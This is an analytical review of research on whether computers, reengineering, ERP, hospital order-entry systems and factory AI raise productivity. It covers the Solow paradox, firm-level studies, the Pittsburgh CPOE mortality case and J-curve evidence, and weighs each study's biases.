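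A better survey would, before anyone knew the results, record how a firm had redesigned its work. It would also take profit figures from the firm's accounts instead of asking the manager. That would remove the effect of the manager's attitude, but well-run firms might still be more likely to redesign their work. The most direct way to avoid this problem is to assign the redesign at random, as a few field experiments have done.

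## Firm statistics: the productivity paradox and the role of organization

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In the surrounding passage, quoted in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014), he pointed out that productivity growth had slowed during the supposed revolution, even in Japan. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox, and economists argued for years about whether computers had failed to raise productivity or the statistics had failed to measure the gains.

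*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reviewed the existing research. Computing power in the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970, while productivity seemed to stagnate, especially in services. Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley, had calculated that output per production worker rose by 16.9 percent between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6 percent.

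Brynjolfsson warned against reading much into national figures. The country's stock of information technology (IT) was worth about a tenth of a year's output. If it earned 20 percent a year, it would raise output by 2 percent. But that stock had taken about 30 years to build up, so the gain would have come to less than 0.1 percent a year. If the technology had lost 20 percent a year, growth would have been lower by the same amount. Too many other things affect an economy for anyone to have noticed either effect. Solow's remark is therefore weak evidence that computers did little good or that they did harm.

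### Which explanation the slogan needs

Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. Mismeasurement means that computers helped in ways the statistics missed. If a clothing maker uses computers to offer more colors and sizes, customers benefit, but the company's cost per shirt goes up and it looks less productive. Cash machines can lower a bank's measured output because customers write fewer checks.

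Lags mean that the benefits come later, after people have learned to use the technology. Redistribution means that computers help one firm at the expense of another, as when better market research wins customers from a rival without adding to total sales. Mismanagement means that firms buy computers they don't need or use them badly. For example, a manager in 1960 did well to gather all available information before making a decision, but one who follows the same rule with a computer may be overwhelmed by reports. Brynjolfsson also mentioned bottlenecks and wrote that firms "must not simply overlay new technology on old processes".

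The claim about broken processes depends on mismanagement being at least part of the explanation. If mismeasurement explains the whole paradox, computers were raising productivity all along and there is no shortfall to blame on bad processes. Redistribution doesn't support the claim either, because it implies that computers were profitable for the firms that bought them. Lags could support it, but only if the delay comes from redesigning the work, in which case a firm that never redesigned anything would keep getting a lower return. If the delay is only the two years staff need to learn the software, the design of the process may not matter.

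Mismanagement includes more than automating broken processes. An executive who buys computers to make his department look important wastes money, but he doesn't necessarily automate a broken process. Brynjolfsson also thought that measurement problems might account for "the lion's share" of the gap between the expected and measured benefits of computers.

One study in Brynjolfsson's review comes closer to the slogan. In 1983, William Cron and Marion Sobol studied 138 medical supply wholesalers and found that computers made no significant difference on average, but that those that invested heavily in them tended to do either very well or very badly. According to Brynjolfsson, this led to the hypothesis that computers help well-organized firms while "only further confusing managers who haven't properly structured production".

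That is one possible reason for the split. Another is that successful wholesalers bought computers because they could afford them, while struggling ones bought them hoping to recover. Brynjolfsson concluded only that the analysis had left out some important variable. Organization is a good candidate, but testing it requires data on how firms are organized.

### What firm-level data changed

The early studies of individual businesses were as discouraging as the national figures. Gary Loveman analyzed 60 business units and estimated that computers had contributed approximately nothing to output. The results improved once researchers had data on more firms and later years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's studies of 1995 and 1996, and one by Frank Lichtenberg, covered about 350 large firms between 1988 and 1992, according to a draft of *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000). Firms with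 more computers produced more than their labor and other capital would predict, and the extra output was worth more than the computers cost.

These studies compared different firms, so some of the output they attributed to computers may have come from good management. To reduce this bias, Brynjolfsson and Hitt next compared growth in computers with growth in output at the same firm. Consistently good management doesn't affect this comparison, because it doesn't change. The version published in 2003 used data on 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers gained about as much output as a normal return on the investment would imply. Over five to seven years, the computers' contribution was up to five times greater.

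Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the contribution grew because firms were reorganizing in the meantime. They describe a wholesaler that installed a computerized inventory system and then changed how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity rose by more than 9 percent a quarter. Its total inventory hardly fell, because it used the space it saved to carry more products. Anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed most of the benefit.

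Errors in the data could also explain part of the rise. Suppose that in a one-year comparison, recording errors vary between firms as much as real growth in computers does. Half of the variation is then noise, which pulls the estimated return down to half its true value. Over seven years the real growth adds up, but only the errors in the first and last records matter, so noise falls to an eighth of the variation and the estimate reaches seven eighths of the true value. That is a 75 percent increase, although the true return never changed. A fivefold rise would require errors much larger than the real one-year changes, so reorganization remains a plausible explanation for much of the rise.

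The normal return in the first year also suggests that computers didn't usually disrupt work badly enough to cause a loss. But this is an average across large firms, both well and badly organized, so a minority may have lost money on their computers while the rest did very well. A firm's gain may also come partly at its competitors' expense, so firm-level data don't rule out the redistribution explanation.

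### Computers and decentralized work

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) added data on how large US firms organized their work. They asked three questions about teamwork, two about who decides the pace and methods of work, and one about employee involvement. Firms scored high if they gave ordinary workers broad jobs and let teams make many of their own decisions.

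They tested for complementarity in two ways, by looking at which firms bought more IT and which got more output from it. Both tests gave evidence that computers and decentralized work are complements. Firms that combined the two also tended to employ more skilled workers.

*Beyond the productivity paradox* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1998), a short article from a few years earlier, has the most relevant result for the bottom end of the scale. It reported that firms with both heavy IT investment and decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither, and that firms can be worse off if they invest in computers without the new ways of working. The estimated effect of IT at the low end was negative, which makes this one of the few statistical results suggesting that IT can do added harm, not just bring a lower return.

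However, the result comes from comparing different firms. The organizational data came from a single point in time, so it isn't known whether a centralized firm's productivity fell after it bought computers. Perhaps struggling centralized firms were especially likely to buy them. Centralized firms also aren't necessarily badly organized, since close supervision may have suited their old technology. The result is better evidence that a mismatch between technology and organization lowers productivity than that computers damage firms with broken processes.

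### American owners in Europe

After 1995, productivity growth sped up in American industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale. It did not speed up in the same industries in Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tests the hypothesis that American management was the reason by looking at American-owned workplaces in Europe.

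Their first data set covers more than 11,000 British workplaces between 1995 and 2003. They compared each workplace with itself over time and accounted for its other equipment, materials and labor. In industries that used IT heavily, 10 percent more computer capital per worker was associated with about 0.5 percent more output per worker in American-owned workplaces, compared with about 0.1 percent in British-owned workplaces and those with other foreign owners. In the remaining industries, American ownership made no clear difference.

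American companies might simply have bought the British workplaces that were already good with computers. Bloom and colleagues checked this by looking at workplaces that changed hands. Their estimates imply the following gains in output per worker from 10 percent more computer capital:

| New owner | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Other foreign | 0.5% | 0.3% |
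| British | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The Americans apparently did not choose workplaces that were already using computers best. If anything, the workplaces they bought had been getting less from their computers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The American advantage was small in the first year after a takeover and became clear only in the second and third years, as one would expect if the new owners needed time to reorganize.

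The takeover evidence is clever but limited. Bloom and colleagues had only 261 observations from before takeovers, against 1,006 from afterwards, and the change in the American advantage was only marginally significant. The large drop at workplaces with new British owners also suggests that the pre-takeover estimates are unreliable. The workplaces that Americans later bought were getting a small gain from computers before the takeover, which fits a lower return rather than a loss.

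Bloom and colleagues then measured management directly. In 2006 they had interviewers telephone managers and ask open questions, such as how the firm promotes its employees. Without telling the managers, the interviewers scored their answers on hiring, promotion, rewards and how the firm deals with poor performers. The researchers matched the scores with accounts and computer records for 720 firms in seven European countries.

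Firms with higher scores gained more from computers. Once Bloom and colleagues controlled for this, the extra gain at American-owned firms shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They roughly estimate from the British data that the stronger American link between IT and productivity explains about half of the gap in productivity growth between the US and Europe.

Their estimates have the same form as the equation b + dM for the effect of technology in a firm with organization M. Here b is 0.143 and d is 0.145, where M is the management score in standard deviations from the average. For a firm with 10 percent more computers per worker, this implies:

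| Management score | Change in sales per worker |
| --- | --- |
| Two standard deviations below average | −1.4% |
| One below | 0.0% |
| Average | +1.4% |
| One above | +2.8% |

The estimated effect of more computers on sales per worker reaches zero at a score about one standard deviation below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 16 percent of firms are below that point, and more computers would lower their sales per worker. This is the most specific estimate in these studies of where a lower return might turn into harm.

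The exact point is uncertain. If the errors in b and d are unrelated, the published margins of error imply that a firm one standard deviation below average might lose or gain about 0.8 percent. The negative figure in the top row is even less certain because few firms score that low. When Bloom and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time, the gain for an average firm disappeared, while d stayed about the same size but became much less precise. The data are consistent with either harm or no effect at the worst-managed firms.

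The score also measures something narrower than the quality of a firm's processes. Bloom and colleagues say they don't assume a higher score means better management, only a different approach to managing people. They also tried scores for shop-floor operations, targets and monitoring, which are closer to what people mean by a well-run process. Firms with higher scores on these also seemed to gain more from computers, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest result therefore concerns firms that reward and promote good workers, and provides little evidence about firms with badly run processes.

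### Computers in police departments

Police departments have no sales, but researchers can count arrests and reported crimes. *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2010) stud

ies American departments from 1987 to 2003, when most of them adopted computers. Garicano and Heaton's 2007 working paper describes about 8,600 agencies that answered at least one survey. They scored each agency by the share of nine jobs, such as dispatching officers or tracking stolen property, that it did with computers. The average rose from 11 to 64 percent.

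Computers alone barely changed the clearance rate, the number of arrests as a share of reported crimes. The rate averaged a little over 22 percent, and computerizing all nine jobs rather than none changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Garicano and Heaton checked whether a benefit appeared later, but departments that had computerized by the previous survey, usually three years earlier, did no better.

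Reported crime rose in police departments that adopted computers, but much of the increase probably came from more complete records. When departments began to keep records on computers, reported offenses rose by about 10 percent. There was no clear increase in homicides, which police nearly always record, or in vehicle thefts, which owners have to report to claim on their insurance.

Departments that went from no computerized jobs to all nine also grew by about 8 percent, hired more technical support staff and wrote more internal policies. Garicano and Heaton call this bureaucratization. If computers caused these changes, the public paid for more staff and equipment without getting more crimes solved.

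The results were better in departments that combined computers with a style of management called Compstat, which the New York Police Department introduced in 1994. Staff mapped crimes as they happened, and commanders had to explain at regular meetings what they were doing about crime in their areas. Garicano and Heaton looked for five elements of this approach: computerized crime analysis, educated or highly trained officers, systematic problem solving, the use of feedback from citizens, and responsibility for a particular area. About 11 percent of the 1,768 departments in this part of the study had all five in at least half the survey years.

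Those departments had clearance rates about 2 percentage points higher, or roughly a tenth above the average. For violent crime, the difference was more than 3 points. None of the five elements had a clear benefit by itself. Departments with computers but without the full combination had an estimated gain of between 0.2 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether the analysis controlled for local poverty and similar conditions. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, so these departments showed no measurable improvement or decline in solving crimes.

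This supports complementarity, as Garicano and Heaton say, but it doesn't show that the computers mattered. They compared departments that had all five elements with departments that had fewer, and did not separately estimate the effect of the four management practices together without computers. Those four might have raised clearance rates just as much with paper maps and pins.

The departments' answers are also unreliable. The police in Little Rock, Arkansas, reported using a particular problem-solving method in 1997, 1999 and 2003, but not in 2000. Because of such inconsistencies, Garicano and Heaton averaged the answers over several years and compared different departments, instead of following each one as it adopted Compstat. They acknowledge that better-managed departments may have been more likely to adopt it, in which case the 2 points are an overestimate.

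### Do better managed firms just buy more computers?

In the European data, firms whose people-management score was one standard deviation higher had about 13 percent more computers per worker. In a simple comparison of firms, some of the benefit of good management will therefore look like a benefit of computers.

The rest of the pattern is harder to explain this way. Bloom and colleagues point out that the bias would have to affect computers but not other equipment, and American-owned workplaces but not those with other foreign owners, and appear only in industries that used IT heavily. That is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence. Garicano and Heaton checked for the opposite bias, in which badly run departments bring in computers as part of a clean-up. They used lawsuits against a department in 1987 as a sign of trouble, and found little evidence that departments with more lawsuits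 computerized faster or slower.

This kind of selection also makes it hard to measure the effect of computers at badly managed firms. Since well-informed managers of disorganized firms will buy few computers, the badly managed firms that do buy many are unusual. Some may have had a good reason that researchers can't see, so their results would understate the harm that computers would do at a typical badly managed firm. Others may have been desperate or careless, so their results would overstate it. Researchers could not determine which bias is larger by collecting more data of the same kind.

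### The paradox returns

The evidence from whole industries is less encouraging than the evidence from firms. Acemoglu and colleagues compared American manufacturing industries that used IT heavily with those that used it less. They found that productivity grew faster in the heavy users, but only on some measures and not after the late 1990s. Output in those industries had fallen relative to the rest of manufacturing, and where productivity had risen, it was because employment had fallen even faster. For example, if an industry's output falls by 10 percent and its workforce by 15 percent, output per worker rises by about 6 percent even though the industry produces less.

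This finding is a reason to doubt that computers brought large gains to everyone who used them, but it doesn't contradict the results for individual firms. Gains that one firm makes at the expense of another in the same industry cancel out in the industry's total, as the redistribution explanation predicts. Much of the American productivity growth that interested Bloom and colleagues was in shops and wholesalers, which a study of manufacturing leaves out. Complementarity could also produce a weak average if a few well organized firms gained a lot while most gained little. But the average would also be weak if computers weren't very useful, and Acemoglu and colleagues didn't compare well organized firms with badly organized ones.

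### Crude measures of organization

These studies measure organization crudely, through six questions about teams, four about managing people and a handful of yes-or-no answers from police departments. None measures how long an invoice waits for a signature or how many suppliers appear twice in the accounts.

Another weakness is that Bloom and colleagues scored management in 2006 and used that score to explain results going back to 1999. They argue that management changes slowly, which is probably true of most firms. But some firms may have improved their management because computers were making them more profitable.

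Random mistakes in the scores would usually make organization look less important than it is. If interviewers sometimes give a good firm a bad score, the low-scoring group will include firms that use computers well, which will raise the group's average gain from computers. The true gap between well and badly organized firms could then be wider than Bloom and colleagues estimated, and the worst firms could be gaining less than they estimated.

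## Before-and-after studies of reengineering, ERP and hospital records

Some of the firm-level studies reduced the bias from good management by comparing each firm with itself over time. Researchers can also study a particular change, such as a new ERP system, by comparing an organization before and after it. But other things may have changed in the same period. A firm that installs ERP in March and closes its worst factory in June will probably look more productive by December, whatever the software did. Some researchers also follow organizations that made no change, which removes the effect of a boom or recession that affected them all, but not the effect of the closed factory.

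### Reengineering at large American firms

Ozcelik (2010), in *Do business process reengineering projects payoff?*, searched news databases for announcements of reengineering projects at the large American companies on the 1998 Fortune 1000 list. He had usable accounts for 832 firms between 1984 and 2004, and 93 of them had carried out a project. He compared each firm's performance during and after its project with its performance before, allowing for size, IT budget, advertising, market share and industry.

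Performance did not change measurably while the projects were under way. Afterwards, sales per employee, return on assets (profit divided by assets) and return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) were all higher. In his model, the gain grows with firm size. For a firm with 20,000 employees, the estimates imply about 4 percent more sales per employee if he counted employees one by one, or 1.3 percent if he counted them in thousands, as financial databases often do. These estimates are for the whole firm, while Ford's 75 percent was for the staff of one department. Halving the cost of a department that accounts for 2 percent of a company's costs, for example, saves the company 1 percent.

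In *Productivity and Performance Effects of Business Process Reengineering* (2011), Altinkemer, Ozcelik and Ozdemir used data on large US firms from 1987 to 2008 and found that return on assets fell significantly in the year a reengineering project began. Performance and productivity improved after that, though the improvement tapered off.

The two results can be reconciled. Ozcelik's earlier study averaged over all the years of a project, so a bad first year and two better ones could cancel out. Profit could also fall in the first year without anyone's work getting worse, because a company usually counts consultants and training as expenses straight away. A first-year fall followed by better years is how the J-curve would appear in a company's accounts. However, the studies share an author and probably many of the same firms, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

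Ozcelik's choice of firms creates two biases. The projects began as early as 1985, but he included only firms on the 1998 list. A company that reengineering had ruined in 1990 would be missing, which makes the results look too good. On the other hand, only 11 percent of his firms had announced a project, far below the 69 percent that CSC Index reported for US companies in 1994. Many of the firms he treated as never having reengineered had presumably done so without a press release. If those projects helped, they narrowed the measured gap between the two groups.

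Of the 93 projects, Ozcelik classified 37 as confined to one function, such as records management or labor scheduling, and 56 as cross-functional. The estimated gain in sales per employee was nearly twice as large for the single-function projects, and the estimated gain in return on assets was five times as large. Only the single-function gains were statistically significant. Altinkemer and colleagues found that firm-wide projects lost more in their first year, and found no clear evidence that they did better later.

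This seems to contradict Hammer, who told managers to think big and called reengineering all or nothing. But the result is tentative, because Ozcelik never tested whether the two groups differed by more than chance would produce. With so few projects, the effect can easily be statistically significant in one group and not in the other, even when the true effects are similar.

Ozcelik's categories don't match Hammer's either. He gives accounts payable as an example of a single function, so Ford's project would probably count as narrow, although it changed how people worked in purchasing and at the loading dock. His cross-functional group includes corporate restructuring and "strategic rethinking", which may involve little redesign of any one process. The result is therefore stronger evidence against vague company-wide programs than against redesigning one process from end to end. This fits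 Davenport and Short's advice to pick a few important processes.

Neither study compares redesigning a process with automating it unchanged. They provide some evidence that reengineering did not usually damage large firms, but a firm that left its process alone and bought better software might have gained just as much.

### ERP: gains, dips and recoveries

Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, had an unusually good record of who installed what. SAP's American arm gave them its sales data for the R/3 package from 1986 to 1998, including the date of each purchase and the date each installation was finished. They matched these with the accounts of about 350 publicly traded adopters. (SAP was not a disinterested party, and one of the researchers was his university's liaison with the company.)

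Adopters were between 1.7 and 4.2 percent more productive than other firms, depending on the method. Much of the data came from before the adopters had finished installing any SAP software, so the difference may have arisen because firms that were already more productive were more likely to buy it. Hitt and colleagues therefore also compared adopters with themselves over time. They measured productivity using both total output and value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials, and repeated the analysis for the large firms whose computer holdings they knew.

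| Change in productivity since before the project | During the project | Just after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adopters, value added | +3.6% | −1.1% |
| All adopters, total output | +2.4% | +0.7% |
| Large firms with computer data, value added | +2.1% | −4.8% |
| Large firms with computer data, total output | +2.5% | −0.4% |

Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest change is at the large firms, where value added fell from 2.1 percent above the starting level to 4.8 percent below it when the project ended. That 6.9-point drop has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way.

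Productivity rose during the project and fell afterwards, the reverse of a J-curve. Hitt and colleagues suggest that parts of the system were working before the firm declared the project complete, and that maintenance costs later offset some of the early savings, such as those from lower stocks. Alternatively, much of the project period may have been preparation, with the main disruption starting when staff had to depend on the new system. In that case, the later drop is the ordinary dip after a launch, and the software explains little of the earlier gain.

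The data stop too soon to settle this. In a survey that Hitt and colleagues cite, installation took 21 months on average, and the first benefits came ten months later. Few of the adopters had been running their systems for ten months by 1998. Investors seem to have expected a recovery, because the adopters' market value was about 8 percent higher just after the project than before it, after adjusting for the firms' assets and the general rise in share prices. But investors in the late 1990s valued many kinds of technology spending generously.

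Hitt and colleagues also checked whether installing more of the package helped. Firms with only the core manufacturing and finance modules were no more productive than firms without SAP. Firms that added human resources had an 8 percent advantage in value added, and those that installed everything had a 7.5 percent advantage. The modules may complement each other until the system becomes too complicated. However, firms with a single module or an unusual pair had the largest advantage, 9 percent. There is no obvious reason why one module should help more than five, so the figures may reflect which firms chose which modules.

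McAfee (2002) studied a single American high-tech manufacturer, so its result is less general but much easier to interpret. The company switched all the departments that filled customer orders to one integrated system at once and did not substantially change its processes at the time, which was close to as-is automation. Orders immediately took longer, and more arrived late. Performance then improved as people learned the system, and after several months both measures were significantly better than before the switch. Changes in the number of orders, production, stocks, staff and new products could not explain the pattern well.

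This is direct evidence against the idea that a firm must redesign its process before software can help. It is weaker evidence about broken processes, since the company's process may have been good already. If the process's main fault was slow handoffs, an integrated system could have sped those up even though the steps stayed the same.

A second single-firm study suggests that software can make later changes easier. *Order Lead-Time Improvement Following Enterprise Information Technology Implementation* reports that Tristen Corporation benefited from ERP partly because the system helped its existing continuous-improvement efforts. This is the opposite of entrenchment, but a firm already committed to continuous improvement is the most likely to keep changing its process after installing software.

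Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) tracked profits and share prices at firms that had announced one of three kinds of system. Among 186 ERP announcements, they found some evidence of higher profitability, mostly at early adopters, but no improvement in stock returns. Profitability and stock returns both improved at the 140 firms that installed supply chain software, which plans purchases, production and deliveries. The researchers found no improvement in either measure at the 80 firms that installed software for managing customer relationships, and no persistent evidence of harm from any of the three kinds of system.

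By contrast, Morris's *Measuring The Impact Of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems On Shareholder Value* found unusually high stock returns for five years at 145 firms that installed ERP between 1994 and 2003. Stock returns are hard to interpret, though, because they reflect changes in what investors expect. If investors correctly expect a system to raise profits, the share price rises when they hear about it, and later returns are normal even though the system worked.

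These studies make it unlikely that ERP usually left large firms worse off for long. Hershey's recovery within a year looks more typical than Birmingham's troubles. But none of the researchers rated the quality of the firms' processes before installation, so the averages could hide losses at disorganized firms.

### The same software at three children's hospitals

Hospitals allow a closer comparison because several installed software from the same company, Cerner, but organized the work around it differently. The software was for computerized physician order entry, in which doctors type orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as illegible prescriptions and wrong doses.

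Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerized physician order entry throughout the hospital in six days in 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) expected to find that it had saved lives. Their paper, *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order entry system*, covers 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80 percent). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57 percent), compared with about 15 if the earlier rate had continued.

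The association became stronger when Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, which makes it less likely that it arose because the children who arrived later were sicker. The odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) were 2.4 times as high in the raw figures and 3.28 times as high after the adjustment, with a plausible range of 1.94 to 5.55.

The hospital changed much more than the order form when it introduced computerized ordering, according to *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006). Staff could no longer send orders until the child was in the hospital and registered. Drugs came from a central pharmacy instead of a smaller one nearby. Doctors and nurses were farther apart while doctors entered orders, and many people's roles changed.

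Joseph Carcillo, one of the doctors who ran the study, said in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* that writing an order on paper had taken seconds, but ordering for a child arriving in intensive care might now take 10 to 20 clicks. Nurses had been able to prepare drugs at the bedside from a dispensing machine. Now the order had to go through the computer first, and the doctor could not add another while a pharmacist was working on it. Carcillo thought the software suited general wards, where patients can wait a few minutes for a drug.

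Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003, after its leaders discussed the problems with their counterparts in Pittsburgh. The hospital prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors had less to enter, kept a way to get emergency drugs without using the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in the death rate in pediatric intensive care over the following 13 months.

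Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford switched to Cerner's system in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst, the doctor in charge of its information systems, said in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) that the hospital had spent 18 months mapping and redesigning its work. Staff wrote about 300 order sets and ran the new system alongside paper before relying on it. Doctors received warnings about dangerous doses but not about drug interactions, which rarely harm children. The hospital could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough, so it kept their orders on paper for six months. Doctors in Pittsburgh had faced a similar registration problem without paper orders to fall back on.

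Deaths across the Stanford hospital fell from 1.01 to 0.72 per 100 discharges. After adjustment, the fall was 20 percent, or about 36 fewer deaths over 18 months.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year of launch | 2002 | 2003 | 2007 |
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | Nearly all inpatients |
| Time studied after launch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
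| Death rate | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | No change found | Fell from 1.01% to 0.72% |
| Urgent orders | Had to go through the computer | Emergency drugs available outside the system | Paper kept for critically ill premature babies |

In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst attributes Stanford's result to shorter waits rather than fewer mistakes. He says that harm from medication was already rare and did not fall significantly, but that urgent drugs, scans and test results came sooner after a doctor ordered them. The laboratory worked no faster, but it received the orders sooner. If he is right, computerized ordering removed a slow handoff at Stanford and added one in Pittsburgh.

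Stanford also customized the software heavily, which ERP vendors usually advise against. Customized software is expensive to upgrade, but software that a hospital can't adapt for a child who needs drugs within minutes may be more dangerous.

### Other explanations for the deaths

Working practices were not the only difference between the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies, even if the software was the same. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, an expert review to which Elkin, Gardner and Geissbuhler contributed, calls the two studies "almost non-comparable". The Pittsburgh study covered the patients most likely to be harmed by a ban on entering orders before they arrived. Such a ban could seriously harm transferred children while barely affecting the death rate of a whole hospital.

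Five months also don't cover every season, and children's illnesses vary by season. Adjusting for how sick the patients were removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. The study had no comparison group, such as transferred children at a hospital that still used paper, so it can't rule out the effect of some other change in Pittsburgh that winter or spring. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007) objects that a study looking back at records cannot establish cause, and notes that staff were trained three months before the launch. Some of the harm may have come from doctors forgetting their training.

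Stanford's result, by contrast, may overstate the software's benefit. Its researchers compared the death rate over 18 months with the software to the average for nearly seven earlier years. If care had been improving throughout, the later rate would have been lower even without the software. The margin of error for the 20 percent fall runs from 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), a press release, acknowledges that other improvements in care may have contributed.

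Studies elsewhere suggest that Pittsburgh was exceptional. Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*, found no change in deaths in an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh. Dunlop, Karambay and Miner, in *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, also found no change in deaths among critically ill emergency patients in Minneapolis. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* reports on a review of 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children. Of the 15 that measured medication errors, 13 found fewer errors, and the drop was significant in nine. Three of the 20 suggested possible harm, and only one found a significant rise in deaths. For adults, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* combined earlier studies and found about half as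 many preventable drug injuries with computerized ordering as with paper.

The Pittsburgh case is still the best evidence of added harm among the cases and studies so far. The outcome was death, which doctors rarely miscount, and the delays are a believable reason for the rise, which was large even after adjustment. According to Longhurst, the rise came entirely from the first three months, and the hospital later reversed it. The reversal did not undo the deaths, so the harm was not temporary in the way a dip in a firm's accounts would be.

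The Pittsburgh case is much weaker evidence for the slogan, because nobody has shown that the hospital's old process was bad. It seems to have worked rather well for these children, since doctors sent orders before the ambulance arrived and nurses had drugs at hand. The new system and its accompanying rules ended both practices. Hershey's software had also disrupted an informal practice that worked. Because Pittsburgh moved its pharmacy work and changed people's roles at the same time, some of the delay might have occurred even with paper orders.

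### Electronic records and hospital costs

*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2014) examined operating costs in thousands of American hospitals between 1996 and 2009. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records had higher costs at first. In places with plenty of IT skill nearby, costs had fallen below their old level after about three years. Hospitals in places with less IT skill still had higher costs after six years.

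Six years is a long time for a J-curve to reach its bottom. The result looks like added harm to those hospitals' budgets, and it comes from a much larger sample than the children's hospitals. It also supports complementarity, since the same kind of technology saved money where hospitals could easily hire people who knew how to use it.

But the supply of IT workers in a town is weak evidence of whether the local hospital had a good process for admitting patients or ordering drugs. A well-run rural hospital may pay more for electronic records because it has to bring in consultants from a distant city. Hospitals in towns with many IT workers also differ from those in towns with few in other ways, including their size and their patients. And a hospital that spends slightly more but makes half as many medication errors may have made a good purchase.

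## Statistics and deployment records on AI inside firms

The most detailed statistics on AI inside firms describe American factories before ChatGPT existed, and they don't cover chatbots or AI agents. McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories for 2021, and analyzed about 28,500 plants. They also followed roughly 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and tracked their growth until 2021. AI in these surveys means machine vision that spots defects, robots that adapt to what they sense, and software that learns to forecast sales or schedule maintenance. About 23 percent of plants used at least one of these technologies in 2021.

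### American factories from 2012 to 2021

In a simple comparison, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use had about 10 percent more value added. But they also tended to be larger and to own more equipment. The advantage disappeared once McElheran and colleagues accounted for size and industry. When they also accounted for management, age and equipment, these plants' total factor productivity was 1.33 percent lower.

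Comparing firms with themselves over time gave a similar answer. Between 2012 and 2017, one standard deviation more AI went along with a productivity loss of about 2 percent. The loss depended heavily on the firm's age. The estimates imply these effects of one standard deviation more AI:

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012 to 2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017 to 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
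| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0.0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.1% | 0.0% |

McElheran and colleagues call the overall pattern a J-curve because firms that used AI early lost productivity at first and then grew faster than others. The recovery in these figures is rather weak. A typical 25-year-old firm lost 2 percent and then gained 0.3 percent over four years, although the two columns measure slightly different things. A 50-year-old firm lost twice as much and gained nothing afterwards. The young firms that did best later had no initial loss.

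The later growth is also less certain than the early loss. The researchers could measure it only at firms that survived until 2021, so their estimate would leave out any firm that AI had driven out of business by 2020. They say the estimate probably still includes some bias in AI's favor.

### Why one estimate is 44 percent

Good firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm it does to productivity. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant uses AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. Their variable was whether the plant's manager said a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed the plant's use of AI.

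Plants without this problem used only slightly more AI, by about 0.083 standard deviations, and the results imply that their productivity was about 5 percent lower. If AI is the only reason for that gap, scaling it to a full standard deviation of AI use gives a 44 percent loss in productivity.

The division multiplies any mistake by 12. If one percentage point of the 5 percent gap has some other cause, such as managers who overrate their plants' skills in general, the estimated loss falls to about 38 percent. Even without such a mistake, the margin of error runs from about 13 to 65 percent. McElheran and colleagues made some sensible checks. For example, small-batch workshops have too little repetition for AI to learn from, so expertise should make no difference to their use of it. The check found that expertise made no clear difference to their AI use or productivity.

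The 44 percent figure also describes an unusual group, the marginal adopters. These plants used AI because they happened to have the expertise and would otherwise have gone without it, and they make up about 3 percent of the sample. The researchers found no clear loss among plants whose managers said AI was already in wide use.

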